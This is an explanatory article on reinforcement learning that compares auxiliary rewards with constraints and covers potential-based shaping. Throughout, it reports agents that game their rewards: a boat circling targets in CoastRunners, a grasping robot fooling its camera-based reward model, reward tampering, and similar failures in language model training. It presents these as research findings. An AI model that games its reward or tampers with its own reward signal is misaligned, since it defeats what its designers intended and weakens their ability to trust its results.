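# Constraints versus auxiliary rewards for encouraging desired behaviour in reinforcement learning

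## What is the difference between rewarding a behaviour and requiring it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions yield the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after each action. Designers usually care about how the agent does its job as well as whether the job gets done. For example, a warehouse robot should check a parcel before sending it out, and a driving program should be smooth as well as quick. There are two standard ways to train an agent to behave as the designer wants. The designer can add an auxiliary reward, an extra term that increases the reward when the agent shows the behaviour, or impose a constraint, which requires the behaviour up to a stated level and leaves the reward for the job unchanged. The two formulas differ by only a few symbols, and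 practitioners often use an auxiliary reward in place of a constraint, but the trained agents can behave quite differently.

Much of the research literature does not discuss this choice, because most papers test algorithms on benchmarks with existing reward functions. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in real applications, how developers specify the reward is a major factor in whether the project works.

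### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot is in a depot with one parcel. At each step it can inspect the parcel or deliver it, and delivery ends the episode, meaning one run of the task. The *state* is the information that affects what happens next, which here is whether the robot still holds the parcel and how many times it has inspected the parcel. The *actions* are "inspect" and "deliver". A *policy*, written π, gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent sometimes picks at random. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

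The *task reward* is the reward for the job itself, before the designer adds anything to influence how the agent does it. The robot gets 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing for any other step. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 if the robot delivers at once and 9 if it inspects first, which delays delivery by one step.

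J(π) is the expected task return of policy π. It is an expectation because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The policy with the highest J delivers immediately, but the designer wants the robot to inspect each parcel once.

### An exchange rate or a level

Let a second signal equal 1 on every step on which the robot inspects and 0 otherwise, and let B(π) be the expected discounted total of that signal. The designer can then set the agent either of two problems:

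- maximise J(π) + βB(π)
- maximise J(π) subject to B(π) ≥ d

In the first, β is the weight on the auxiliary reward. If β is constant throughout training, the objective is a *fixed weighted sum*. In the second, d is the level of the behaviour that the designer requires, here 1. Three simple policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Task return J | Inspection return B | Weighted sum | Meets B ≥ 1? |
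|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Inspect once, then deliver | 9 | 1 | 9 + β | Yes |
| Inspect twice, then deliver | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 + 1.9β | Yes |

The weighted sum makes inspections and deliveries interchangeable at a fixed rate. A first inspection adds β to the total but delays delivery by a step, which subtracts 1. A second adds 0.9β and subtracts a further 0.9. At β = 0.5, neither inspection is worth the delay. If β is raised to 1.5, the totals for zero, one and two inspections are 10, 10.5 and 10.95, so the robot does better by inspecting twice even if one inspection is enough.

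Under the constraint, delivering at once is out of bounds, and the best of the remaining policies is the one with the highest J. A second inspection still costs 0.9 and now earns nothing, so the robot has no reason to make it. Once there is enough of the behaviour, then, each further unit is worth β in the first problem and zero in the second. (A designer can get a similar effect with a *violation penalty*, which is zero whenever the agent meets the requirement and positive only when it falls short.)

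The two problems also call for different knowledge. To choose β, the designer has to know what an inspection is worth in units of delivery. In *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that such a coefficient has no meaning on its own. It weighs two quantities that may have different units, its effect on the outcome is hard to predict, and a value that works on one task may fail on the next. In one of their examples, searching for a coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its parameters took seven full training runs. They note that a constrained method can reach the same target in one run.

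Choosing d means deciding how much of the behaviour is enough, in the behaviour's own units. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses a navigation task in which the agent should look at a marker 90% of the time and stay off forbidden ground 99% of the time. The designer can use these percentages directly as thresholds when the signal is an indicator, equal to 1 on steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 elsewhere. To express the same requirements as rewards, the designer has to invent a weight for each. If a weight is too low, the agent ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the requirement distracts the agent from the main task.

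Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas lowering d from 1 to 0.8 openly changes what the designer asked for. This point about accountability seems to me especially relevant when requirements are too strong.

However, a designer may have little idea what level to require when the signal is harder to interpret than a rate, such as a sum of forces or speeds. Roy and colleagues mention earlier simulated-robot experiments in which the researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find the typical range of values. Some preferences also have no natural level, such as wanting a robot to be quieter, other things equal. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly leave these soft preferences to penalties or to methods that balance several objectives.

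### Constrained Markov decision processes

The second problem is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. The agent must maximise its return while keeping the expected totals of one or more other signals within stated limits. A signal limited by a constraint is called a *cost*, and its limit is the *threshold*. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, sets out the usual form, in which the expected discounted cost must not exceed the threshold. The designer can write an "at least" requirement in this form by flipping its sign. A policy that satisfies every constraint is *feasible*, and the solution of a CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest return.

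B(π) ≥ 1 restricts only an average over episodes, so a robot can also reach an average of 1 by inspecting a little over half of its parcels twice and the rest never. Its expected task return is 9, the same as for a robot that inspects every parcel once. A designer who needs every parcel inspected does better with a cost that is 1 if the robot delivers an uninspected parcel and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of zero. Because this cost is never negative, an average of zero rules out even occasional breaches. The feasible policies now include inspecting once and delivering, inspecting five times and delivering, and never delivering. The first of these has the highest return.

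The *occupancy measure* of a policy measures how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The robot that inspects once does so at step 0, which counts as 1, and delivers at step 1, which counts as 0.9. Multiplying each entry by its task reward and adding the results gives the task return, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using the inspection signal instead gives the inspection return, 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Many texts rescale the entries so that they sum to one. Returns and costs are linear in the occupancy measure because each is a sum of its entries multiplied by numbers that do not depend on the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses this fact to show that in a finite problem the search for a feasible policy reduces to solving a set of linear equations and inequalities.

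CMDPs come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as queues and networks well. The standard reference is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies a controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. Typical quantities are delays, losses and throughput. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (*Mathematics of Operations Research*, 1994) had already treated the discounted case and defined occupancy measures for it.

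Telecommunications shows why engineers first wanted constraints. Altman's survey chapter, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes contracts under which a network kept each user's delay and data loss within fixed bounds, as long as the user's traffic kept to agreed terms. These contracts set limits but gave the operator no rate for trading one user's delay against another's throughput. According to Roy and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers adopted constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) mostly for safety. Roy and colleagues were interested more broadly in getting an agent to behave as its designer intended.

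### A means or a requirement

Whether an added signal has worked depends on why the designer added it. Sometimes the behaviour is a means to doing the task well. The best task policy already includes it, and the designer only wants the agent to find that policy sooner. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, an agent has to clean up dirt on a grid of 25 cells, few of which affect its reward. An agent that starts by moving at random seldom learns anything useful there, so Osei added a reward for getting closer to the next piece of dirt or to the bin. Any good cleaner goes to the dirt anyway, so the extra reward was meant only to speed up learning. Osei used potential-based shaping, which provably doesn't change the best policy.

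In other cases the behaviour is an additional requirement that the best task policy does not meet. Inspection is such a requirement for the parcel robot. It lowers the return from 10 to 9, so the robot skips it more reliably as it gets better at its task.

The same behaviour can move from one category to the other if the task changes. Suppose one parcel in five is damaged, delivering a damaged parcel earns nothing, and a robot that finds damage can swap the parcel without losing another step. Delivering at once then earns 8 on average, and inspecting first earns 9. Inspection is now a means to a higher task reward, so training on that reward alone encourages it.

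Sutton and Barto, in lecture slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. This is sound advice when a behaviour is only a means to the goal, but a required behaviour is part of what the designer wants, so a task reward that omits it specifies a different task.

The *intended optimum* is the policy with the highest task return among those that show the required behaviour. If the behaviour is a means, the best task policy already shows it and is therefore the intended optimum. If the behaviour is a requirement, the intended optimum is a different policy with a lower task return. For the original parcel robot, the intended optimum is to inspect once and then deliver, which lowers the task return from 10 to 9. An auxiliary reward for a means should therefore not change the best policy. For a requirement, the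 added term has to make the intended optimum the best policy; a weight that produces two inspections per parcel is too large. A constraint on a means does not change which policy is best, since the best task policy already satisfies it.

*Reward hacking* is an informal term for an agent raising its training reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. Osei and others also call it specification gaming. It can happen because the training reward is often a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for floor that looks clean to a sensor can put a rug over the dirt. Adding a penalty with a fixed weight does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, includes a comparison in which the program earns reward for student engagement, minus fixed multiples of two costs related to learning.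 This combined reward does not guarantee that the costs stay within their limits, and if engagement adds more than the penalties subtract, reward hacking can still earn the highest total.

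## How do agents exploit auxiliary rewards?

### A bonus for every inspection

In the parcel robot example, we can calculate exactly how a bonus changes the best policy. As before, delivery earns 10 and ends the episode, each inspection delays delivery by one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants one inspection per parcel, so they add a bonus of β for each inspection.

Every inspection earns the same β, so the number of past inspections makes no difference to what the robot can still earn. It faces the same choice at every step, and the highest return it can get from there, V, is always the same too. Delivering now is worth 10. Inspecting is worth β now plus V one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9V. Therefore

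V = max(10, β + 0.9V)

If inspecting is the better choice now, it will also be the better choice next time, so the robot never delivers. The return from always inspecting satisfies V = β + 0.9V, so V = 10β. This is more than the return of 10 from delivering at once only if β is above 1. If β is below 1, the robot does best to deliver at once, and if β is exactly 1, every policy has a return of 10.

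So no value of β makes the intended optimum the only best policy. At β = 1.5, two inspections earn more than one, but three earn more than two (11.36 against 10.95), and the total keeps rising towards 15 as the robot delays delivery. If a designer raises β gradually, the robot will switch from never inspecting to never delivering just past β = 1.

This happens because the task return J and the inspection return B always add up to 10 in this problem. Replacing B with 10 − J turns the weighted sum J + βB into 10β + (1 − β)J. A bonus β below 1 therefore shrinks the differences in task return between policies, a bonus of 1 cancels them, and a larger bonus reverses them.

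The same kind of test applies to any auxiliary reward. Call the intended policy π°. It stays optimal only if no other policy has a higher weighted sum, which means that

β(B(π) − B(π°)) ≤ J(π°) − J(π) for every policy π

The left side is the extra auxiliary return a rival policy collects, and the right side is the task return it gives up. Rivals that show more of the behaviour than π° set an upper bound on β, and rivals that show less of it but do the task better set a lower bound. For the parcel robot, delivering at once sets a lower bound of 1 and inspecting twice sets an upper bound of 1, so no value of β lies between them.

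A wider range of bonuses works when the behaviour helps with the task. In the variant where one parcel in five is damaged, delivering at once earns 8 and inspecting first earns 9, so the robot inspects even without a bonus. Any bonus below 1 is harmless, but one just above 1 again makes the robot inspect forever. The designer can remove this limit by rewarding only the first inspection. A second inspection then lowers the return by 0.9 and earns no bonus, so any β above 1 also gives the intended policy. The reward now depends on whether the robot has already inspected, so the state has to include this information.

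The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every policy. A designer choosing β will compare the intended policy with the few alternatives they think of, while a learning algorithm tries a great many.

### Loops

Inspecting forever is the simplest kind of loop that gains reward. The robot collects a bonus, ends up in the same state, and can collect the bonus again. In larger problems, a loop may take many steps and the agent may lose reward on some of them, but it still gains overall if the bonuses on one circuit outweigh the losses.

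In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example in which an agent moves along a row of positions to a goal. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so stepping forward and back earns a net 1 and leaves the agent where it began. Without discounting, the agent can earn an unlimited total by repeating these two steps, but it can earn the 100 only once.

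A bonus that is harmless at one discount factor can make such a loop the better choice at a higher one. With a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling forever gives a return of about 51, while an agent four moves from the goal gets about 103 by going straight there. With a factor of 0.999, shuttling gives about 500 and the direct route about 106, so the agent does better to keep shuttling.

The slides use this example to explain a well-known case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle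 that brought it closer to the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced bugs of this sort to added rewards that are not potential-based.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other standard example, a boat in a video game called CoastRunners. Most people would understand the aim of the game as finishing a race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the training reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20% more on average than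 human players.

According to OpenAI, the agent scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so more training would not have corrected the behaviour. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits because the targets mark out the route, but this case is more extreme than the bicycle example because the score included no direct reward for progress that could have outweighed the targets.

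Both cases are old and involve agents that were small by current standards, but a loop of actions that yields a net gain in reward does so for an agent of any size. Similar failures now occur in the training of language models.

An obvious fix is to reward each piece of progress only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street panoramas and reaches its goal when it is within 100 metres of it. To help it learn, the researchers added early rewards that start at 200 metres from the goal and rise to the full goal reward at 100. At 150 metres the early reward is half the goal reward, so an agent that could collect it at every step would accumulate a lot of reward by staying there. The researchers therefore gave it only once per panorama, and only when the agent was getting closer. They note that an agent could still earn slightly more by taking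 a longer path. They trained with the early rewards but counted only rewards at the goal in their reported results.

Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) use a similar limit in *ELLA* for agents that follow written instructions in a simulated grid of rooms. An agent told to put a red ball next to a green key can earn a bonus for completing the simpler instruction "go to the red ball", but at most once per episode. They cite the bicycle as the kind of failure they want to avoid. This limit stops loops, but the agent can still gain by detouring for a bonus it does not need, so they also subtract the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward of every successful episode.

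### Episodes that end too late or too soon

Auxiliary rewards can also affect how long episodes last. Roy and colleagues point out that a positive bonus can lead an agent to delay the end of an episode to collect more bonuses, and a penalty can lead it to end the episode as soon as possible. They advise designers to think about how episodes end before choosing between a bonus and a penalty.

This can happen even if the added reward isn't tied to any particular behaviour. Suppose the parcel robot earns a constant c on every step. Delivering at once then gives a return of 10 + c, while never delivering gives 10c. If c is above 10/9 (about 1.11), the robot's best policy is never to deliver. If the task never ended, the same constant would add 10c to the return of every policy, so it wouldn't change which policy was best.

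*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this effect. In a problem with three states, the agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should keep alternating, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should end the episode at once. The tasks test algorithms that learn a reward from an expert's behaviour and then train on it. An algorithm that happens to learn negative rewards everywhere will do well on the second version and badly on the first. A high score on an ordinary benchmark may therefore only mean that the algorithm's bias suits the task.

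This bias is a known problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a second network scores how closely each action resembles an expert's and the agent's reward is a function of that score. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two effects. If the function is always positive, agents tend to prolong the episode. If it is never positive, as with the commonly used logarithm of a probability, they tend to end the episode as quickly as possible, even without completing the task.

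*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent remains forever, with a reward of its own. The parcel robot with its constant c would then keep earning c after delivery. Those later rewards are worth 0.9c/(1 − 0.9) = 9c at the moment of delivery, so every policy gains 10c in total, which restores the original ranking. The paper's algorithm learns the final state's reward from demonstrations. The state's value can also be calculated directly, as in this example, but the researchers found that version much less stable in practice.

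The remedy depends on all endings of an episode being alike. *Addressing reward bias* argues that when only some endings complete the task, the agent may learn to end the episode without learning to complete it successfully.

Penalties cause a similar problem in physical control. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a simulated pendulum that a controller must balance upright, in episodes that stop early if the pendulum strays too far. When the controller minimised accumulated cost, early stopping created a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. In this solution, the controller drove the pendulum out of bounds so that no further costs built up. The problem disappeared when the researchers added an *alive bonus*, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends.

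### Overpayment and misleading signals

An alive bonus also needs a suitable weight. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, which earned the bonus on every step until it fell. To keep the comparison fair, the trained walkers were tested without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 clearly did best. A basic walking gait was too difficult to discover without a bonus, but when the bonus was too large, the learning algorithm exploited it and neglected the other parts of the reward. The result shows that a bonus can be necessary for learning and still do harm if its weight is too large. Testing three values on one walker doesn't show where the useful range begins and ends.

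Driving programs often combine several auxiliary rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers and identified reward shaping with high confidence in 13. Four of the 13 penalise the car for leaving the centre of its lane, and others penalise it for changing lanes or for overlapping a lane boundary. Good drivers sometimes have to do all three, for example to pass a parked van. If the penalty is larger than the value of getting past, the agent maximises its reward by staying behind the van.

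*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar outcome. Rewarding a car for staying near the centre of the lane helps it learn quickly to keep on the road, but combined with safety rewards, it may lead the car to follow slow vehicles indefinitely. The survey calls this a local optimum, so it differs from the boat in the lagoon. Overtaking might earn more overall, but a car that has learned to follow safely would have to give up some reward at first to discover this. Choosing β to satisfy the condition above makes the intended policy optimal, but does not ensure that training finds it. The survey still considers shaping useful for driving if developers check carefully for side effects.

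A designer can also get the weight right but choose the wrong signal. B(π) is the total of what the sensor or program records, which may not be the desired behaviour. If the inspection signal is 1 whenever the parcel robot's scanner switches on, the robot can earn the bonus by scanning the wall. Rewarding only the first scan does not help, because scanning the wall once and then delivering the parcel earns as much as inspecting the parcel and then delivering it. If turning the parcel to face the scanner takes an extra step, scanning the wall earns more.

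*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a real case from 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera in a way that caused the model computing its reward to reward it incorrectly. A constraint based on the output of such a model would have the same fault.

An agent might also interfere with the sensor itself or with the memory that stores the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering and often treat it as separate from reward hacking, but Skalse and colleagues count it as a special case. They point out that if the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle prohibit it like any other behaviour.

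### When can training on a proxy do no harm?

In all of these failures, the training reward ranks some policies differently from the designer. Skalse and colleagues ask how closely the two rankings must agree to rule out reward hacking altogether. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy. The pair is *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, it is *unhackable*. The rankings in an unhackable pair can differ only where two policies tie under one reward and not under the other.

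Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little interest. If both rewards rank all policies in the same order, they are *equivalent*, and the proxy is as good as the true reward. If one of them gives every policy the same return, it is *trivial*, and the agent learns nothing from training on it. A designer would hope for something in between, such as a proxy that leaves out some details of the true reward but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

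The paper's first example suggests that an unhackable proxy is possible. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's reward. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it cannot increase its proxy return while reducing the number of clean rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

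The first of these results holds only if the robot does not act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so on half of all days, chosen at random, averages 0.5 on both. The second robot is better under the proxy but worse for the owner, so the pair of reward functions is hackable if random behaviour is allowed.

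Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy and all those with close action probabilities. The set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state meets this condition. On such a set, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that one of the two rewards must be constant, but this omits the case where they are equivalent.

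The result is so strong because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can flip a coin at the start of an episode and then stick to the result. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. By linearity, its return rises steadily with λ under both rewards.
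3. Take any other policy π. Some value of λ gives the same return as π under the first reward, and some value gives the same return as π under the second.
4. If those two values differ, choose a λ between them. The resulting mixture is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So the two values must be equal for every π, and both rewards put all policies in the same order.

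A policy that depends only on the current state cannot base later actions on an earlier coin flip. In a corridor, flipping a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" produces an agent that keeps going in one direction, while averaging the two policies' action probabilities produces one that wanders back and forth. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues instead show that small changes in the action probabilities can shift the occupancy measure in any feasible direction. Therefore, unless the two rewards are equivalent or one is trivial, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other.

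The parcel robot's bonus fits the theorem. The task reward with a bonus of β per inspection is equivalent to the task reward alone when β is below 1, is trivial when β is exactly 1, and forms a hackable pair with the task reward when β is above 1.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. If at least two policies in a finite set have different occupancy measures, then for every reward there is a second reward that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find this second reward by gradually changing the first towards one that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the second reward is one at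 which such a tie occurs. The deterministic policies of a finite problem form a finite set, which is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy worked at first. This exception has limited practical use because many deep reinforcement learning methods train policies that choose actions partly at random.

The theorem also does not predict that any particular training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair is hackable if two suitable policies exist anywhere in the set, even if no learning algorithm would move from one to the other and even if the loss in true return is tiny. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. In one of their examples, a dishwashing agent could solve climate change. A policy that did so would have a high true return and a low proxy return, which makes the pair hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes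 is very unlikely to find it.

In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), training on deliberately imperfect proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs, the true and proxy returns rose together for a while, then the true return suddenly collapsed as the proxy return kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or how hard the agent optimises. They list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to optimising rewards. A constraint does limit the set of policies, but their theorem on reward hacking usually still applies. If some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, so do the policies close to it, and the feasible set contains an open set. An agent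 can then still hack an imperfect task reward while satisfying the constraint.

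## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Skalse and colleagues proved that an added reward is safe from hacking over the usual set of policies only if the combined reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task reward does. Ng, Harada and Russell found a large family of added rewards, now called *potential-based shaping*, that meet this condition. Osei's cleaning agent used a reward of this kind.

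### Rewarding changes in potential

The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. In a navigation task, for example, states nearer the goal might have a higher potential. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and loses by moving back. Over three steps, the discounted total of these rewards is

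[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over N steps, this telescoping sum equals γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The other term shrinks to zero in an episode that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the final state a potential of zero. Only the equal change from Φ(s₀) is then left, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

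The formula also prevents an agent from accumulating bonuses by moving in loops. Klassen's shuttling agent earned a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. Without discounting, a potential that rises by 3 per position still adds 3 for a step forward but subtracts 3 for a step back, so the agent receives only the two task rewards of −1 on each circuit.

With discounting, the γ in the formula has to be the agent's discount factor. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 counts the 3 it loses one step later as only 2.97, so it gains 0.03 of shaping reward on each circuit.

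Potential-based shaping does not favour idling, even when an idle agent earns a positive shaping reward on every step. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that stands still forever at distance 10 earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that walks straight to the goal from the same place also collects exactly 10 in shaping rewards, and gets the task reward as well.

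### The parcel robot with shaping

To apply shaping to the parcel robot, the designer has the state record whether the robot has inspected the parcel it is holding. The state "inspected but not delivered" gets a potential of k, and every other state, including the end, gets a potential of 0. The first inspection then earns 0.9k, each further inspection earns 0.9k − k = −0.1k, and delivering an inspected parcel earns 10 − k.

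| Policy | Discounted rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 10 | 10 |
| Inspect once, then deliver | 0.9k + 0.9(10 − k) | 9 |
| Inspect twice, then deliver | 0.9k − 0.09k + 0.81(10 − k) | 8.1 |
| Inspect forever | 0.9k − 0.09k − 0.081k − … | 0 |

k cancels out in every row. If k is 100, the robot gains 90 by inspecting, and the later deduction of 100 is worth 90 after discounting. No potential can make this robot inspect, because shaping cannot make a behaviour optimal when the task reward disfavours it. Shaping can still speed up learning of a behaviour that the task reward already favours.

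Inspection is such a behaviour in the variant where one parcel in five is damaged. The highest return available is 9 from the start and 10 after an inspection. If the designer uses these values as the potentials, inspecting now earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, while delivering at once earns 8 − 9 = −1 on average, so even a robot that considered only its next reward would correctly choose to inspect.

The highest return available from each state is therefore an ideal potential. A designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train the robot, so designers use rough estimates instead. Ng, Harada and Russell give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals an agent has reached, and report that such potentials can greatly reduce learning time.

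### In what sense is this the only safe form?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer can assume something further about the task reward or how actions lead from one state to another. Suppose an added reward totals more along one path from a state than along another. If the task reward favours the second path by less than this difference, the addition reverses the choice. Potential-based rewards avoid this because they total the same along every path from a given state.

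The 1999 proof assumed that the designer knew nothing about which states could follow which. In practice a designer may know, for instance, that a robot on a grid cannot jump between distant cells. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form given some knowledge of this kind, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. For example, no other form can be safe when the designer knows that the task takes place on a grid but not where the walls are.

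A designer who knows the whole task can choose from a wider range of added rewards. In the damaged-parcel variant, a bonus below 1 for every inspection leaves the best policy unchanged, although it is not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. But the designer has to know how the returns of different policies compare, which is usually what training is meant to find out.

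### What happens at the end of an episode?

The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), the agent prefers the first, even though it has no task reward.

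The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) causes this because it depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on its actions. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward on the last step to zero, but the potentials one step earlier can then cause the same problem. The fix is to keep the last shaping reward and set the final state's potential to zero. This rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state at the cut-off counts as final in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

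Like *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Jenner and colleagues treat a final state as one the agent never leaves. The agent then earns γΦ − Φ on every later step. These rewards add up to −Φ, which cancels the leftover term. Training code usually stops when the agent reaches the final state, so the agent never receives the cancelling rewards.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer treats "inspected" as a lasting property and leaves the potential at k after delivery. Inspecting once and then delivering now returns 9 + 0.81k, which beats delivering at once if k is above about 1.23. The designer then gets the wanted behaviour, but only because the added reward is no longer neutral. It has the same effect as adding 0.9k to the reward for delivering an inspected parcel.

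The same distinction applies to language models, where an episode is one response and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use a discount factor of 1, so a leftover term would not shrink however long the response was. The survey calls extra rewards for length, format and style "reward shaping". But a reward for a property of the finished response is the kind of end term that the theorem requires to be zero. It is therefore an ordinary auxiliary reward and can change which response is best.

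### Potentials that depend on time or actions

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, for example by learning it. Devlin and Kudenko published the rule for this case in 2012, and Jenner and colleagues also derive it. The added reward becomes γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), and the sum still telescopes, provided the code uses the same value of the potential when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. If the code updates the potential between the two steps and subtracts the new value, the terms don't fully cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

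Potentials that also depend on the action, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003, can change the best policy unless the agent corrects for them. The added reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Suppose the designer tries to encourage inspection by giving the first "inspect" action a potential of k and everything else 0. The return from inspecting once and then delivering falls from 9 to 9 − k, so the potential discourages inspection. To correct this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it compares actions, which restores the original comparison between 9 and 10.

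### Shaping as a first guess

Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning stores these estimates in a table. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

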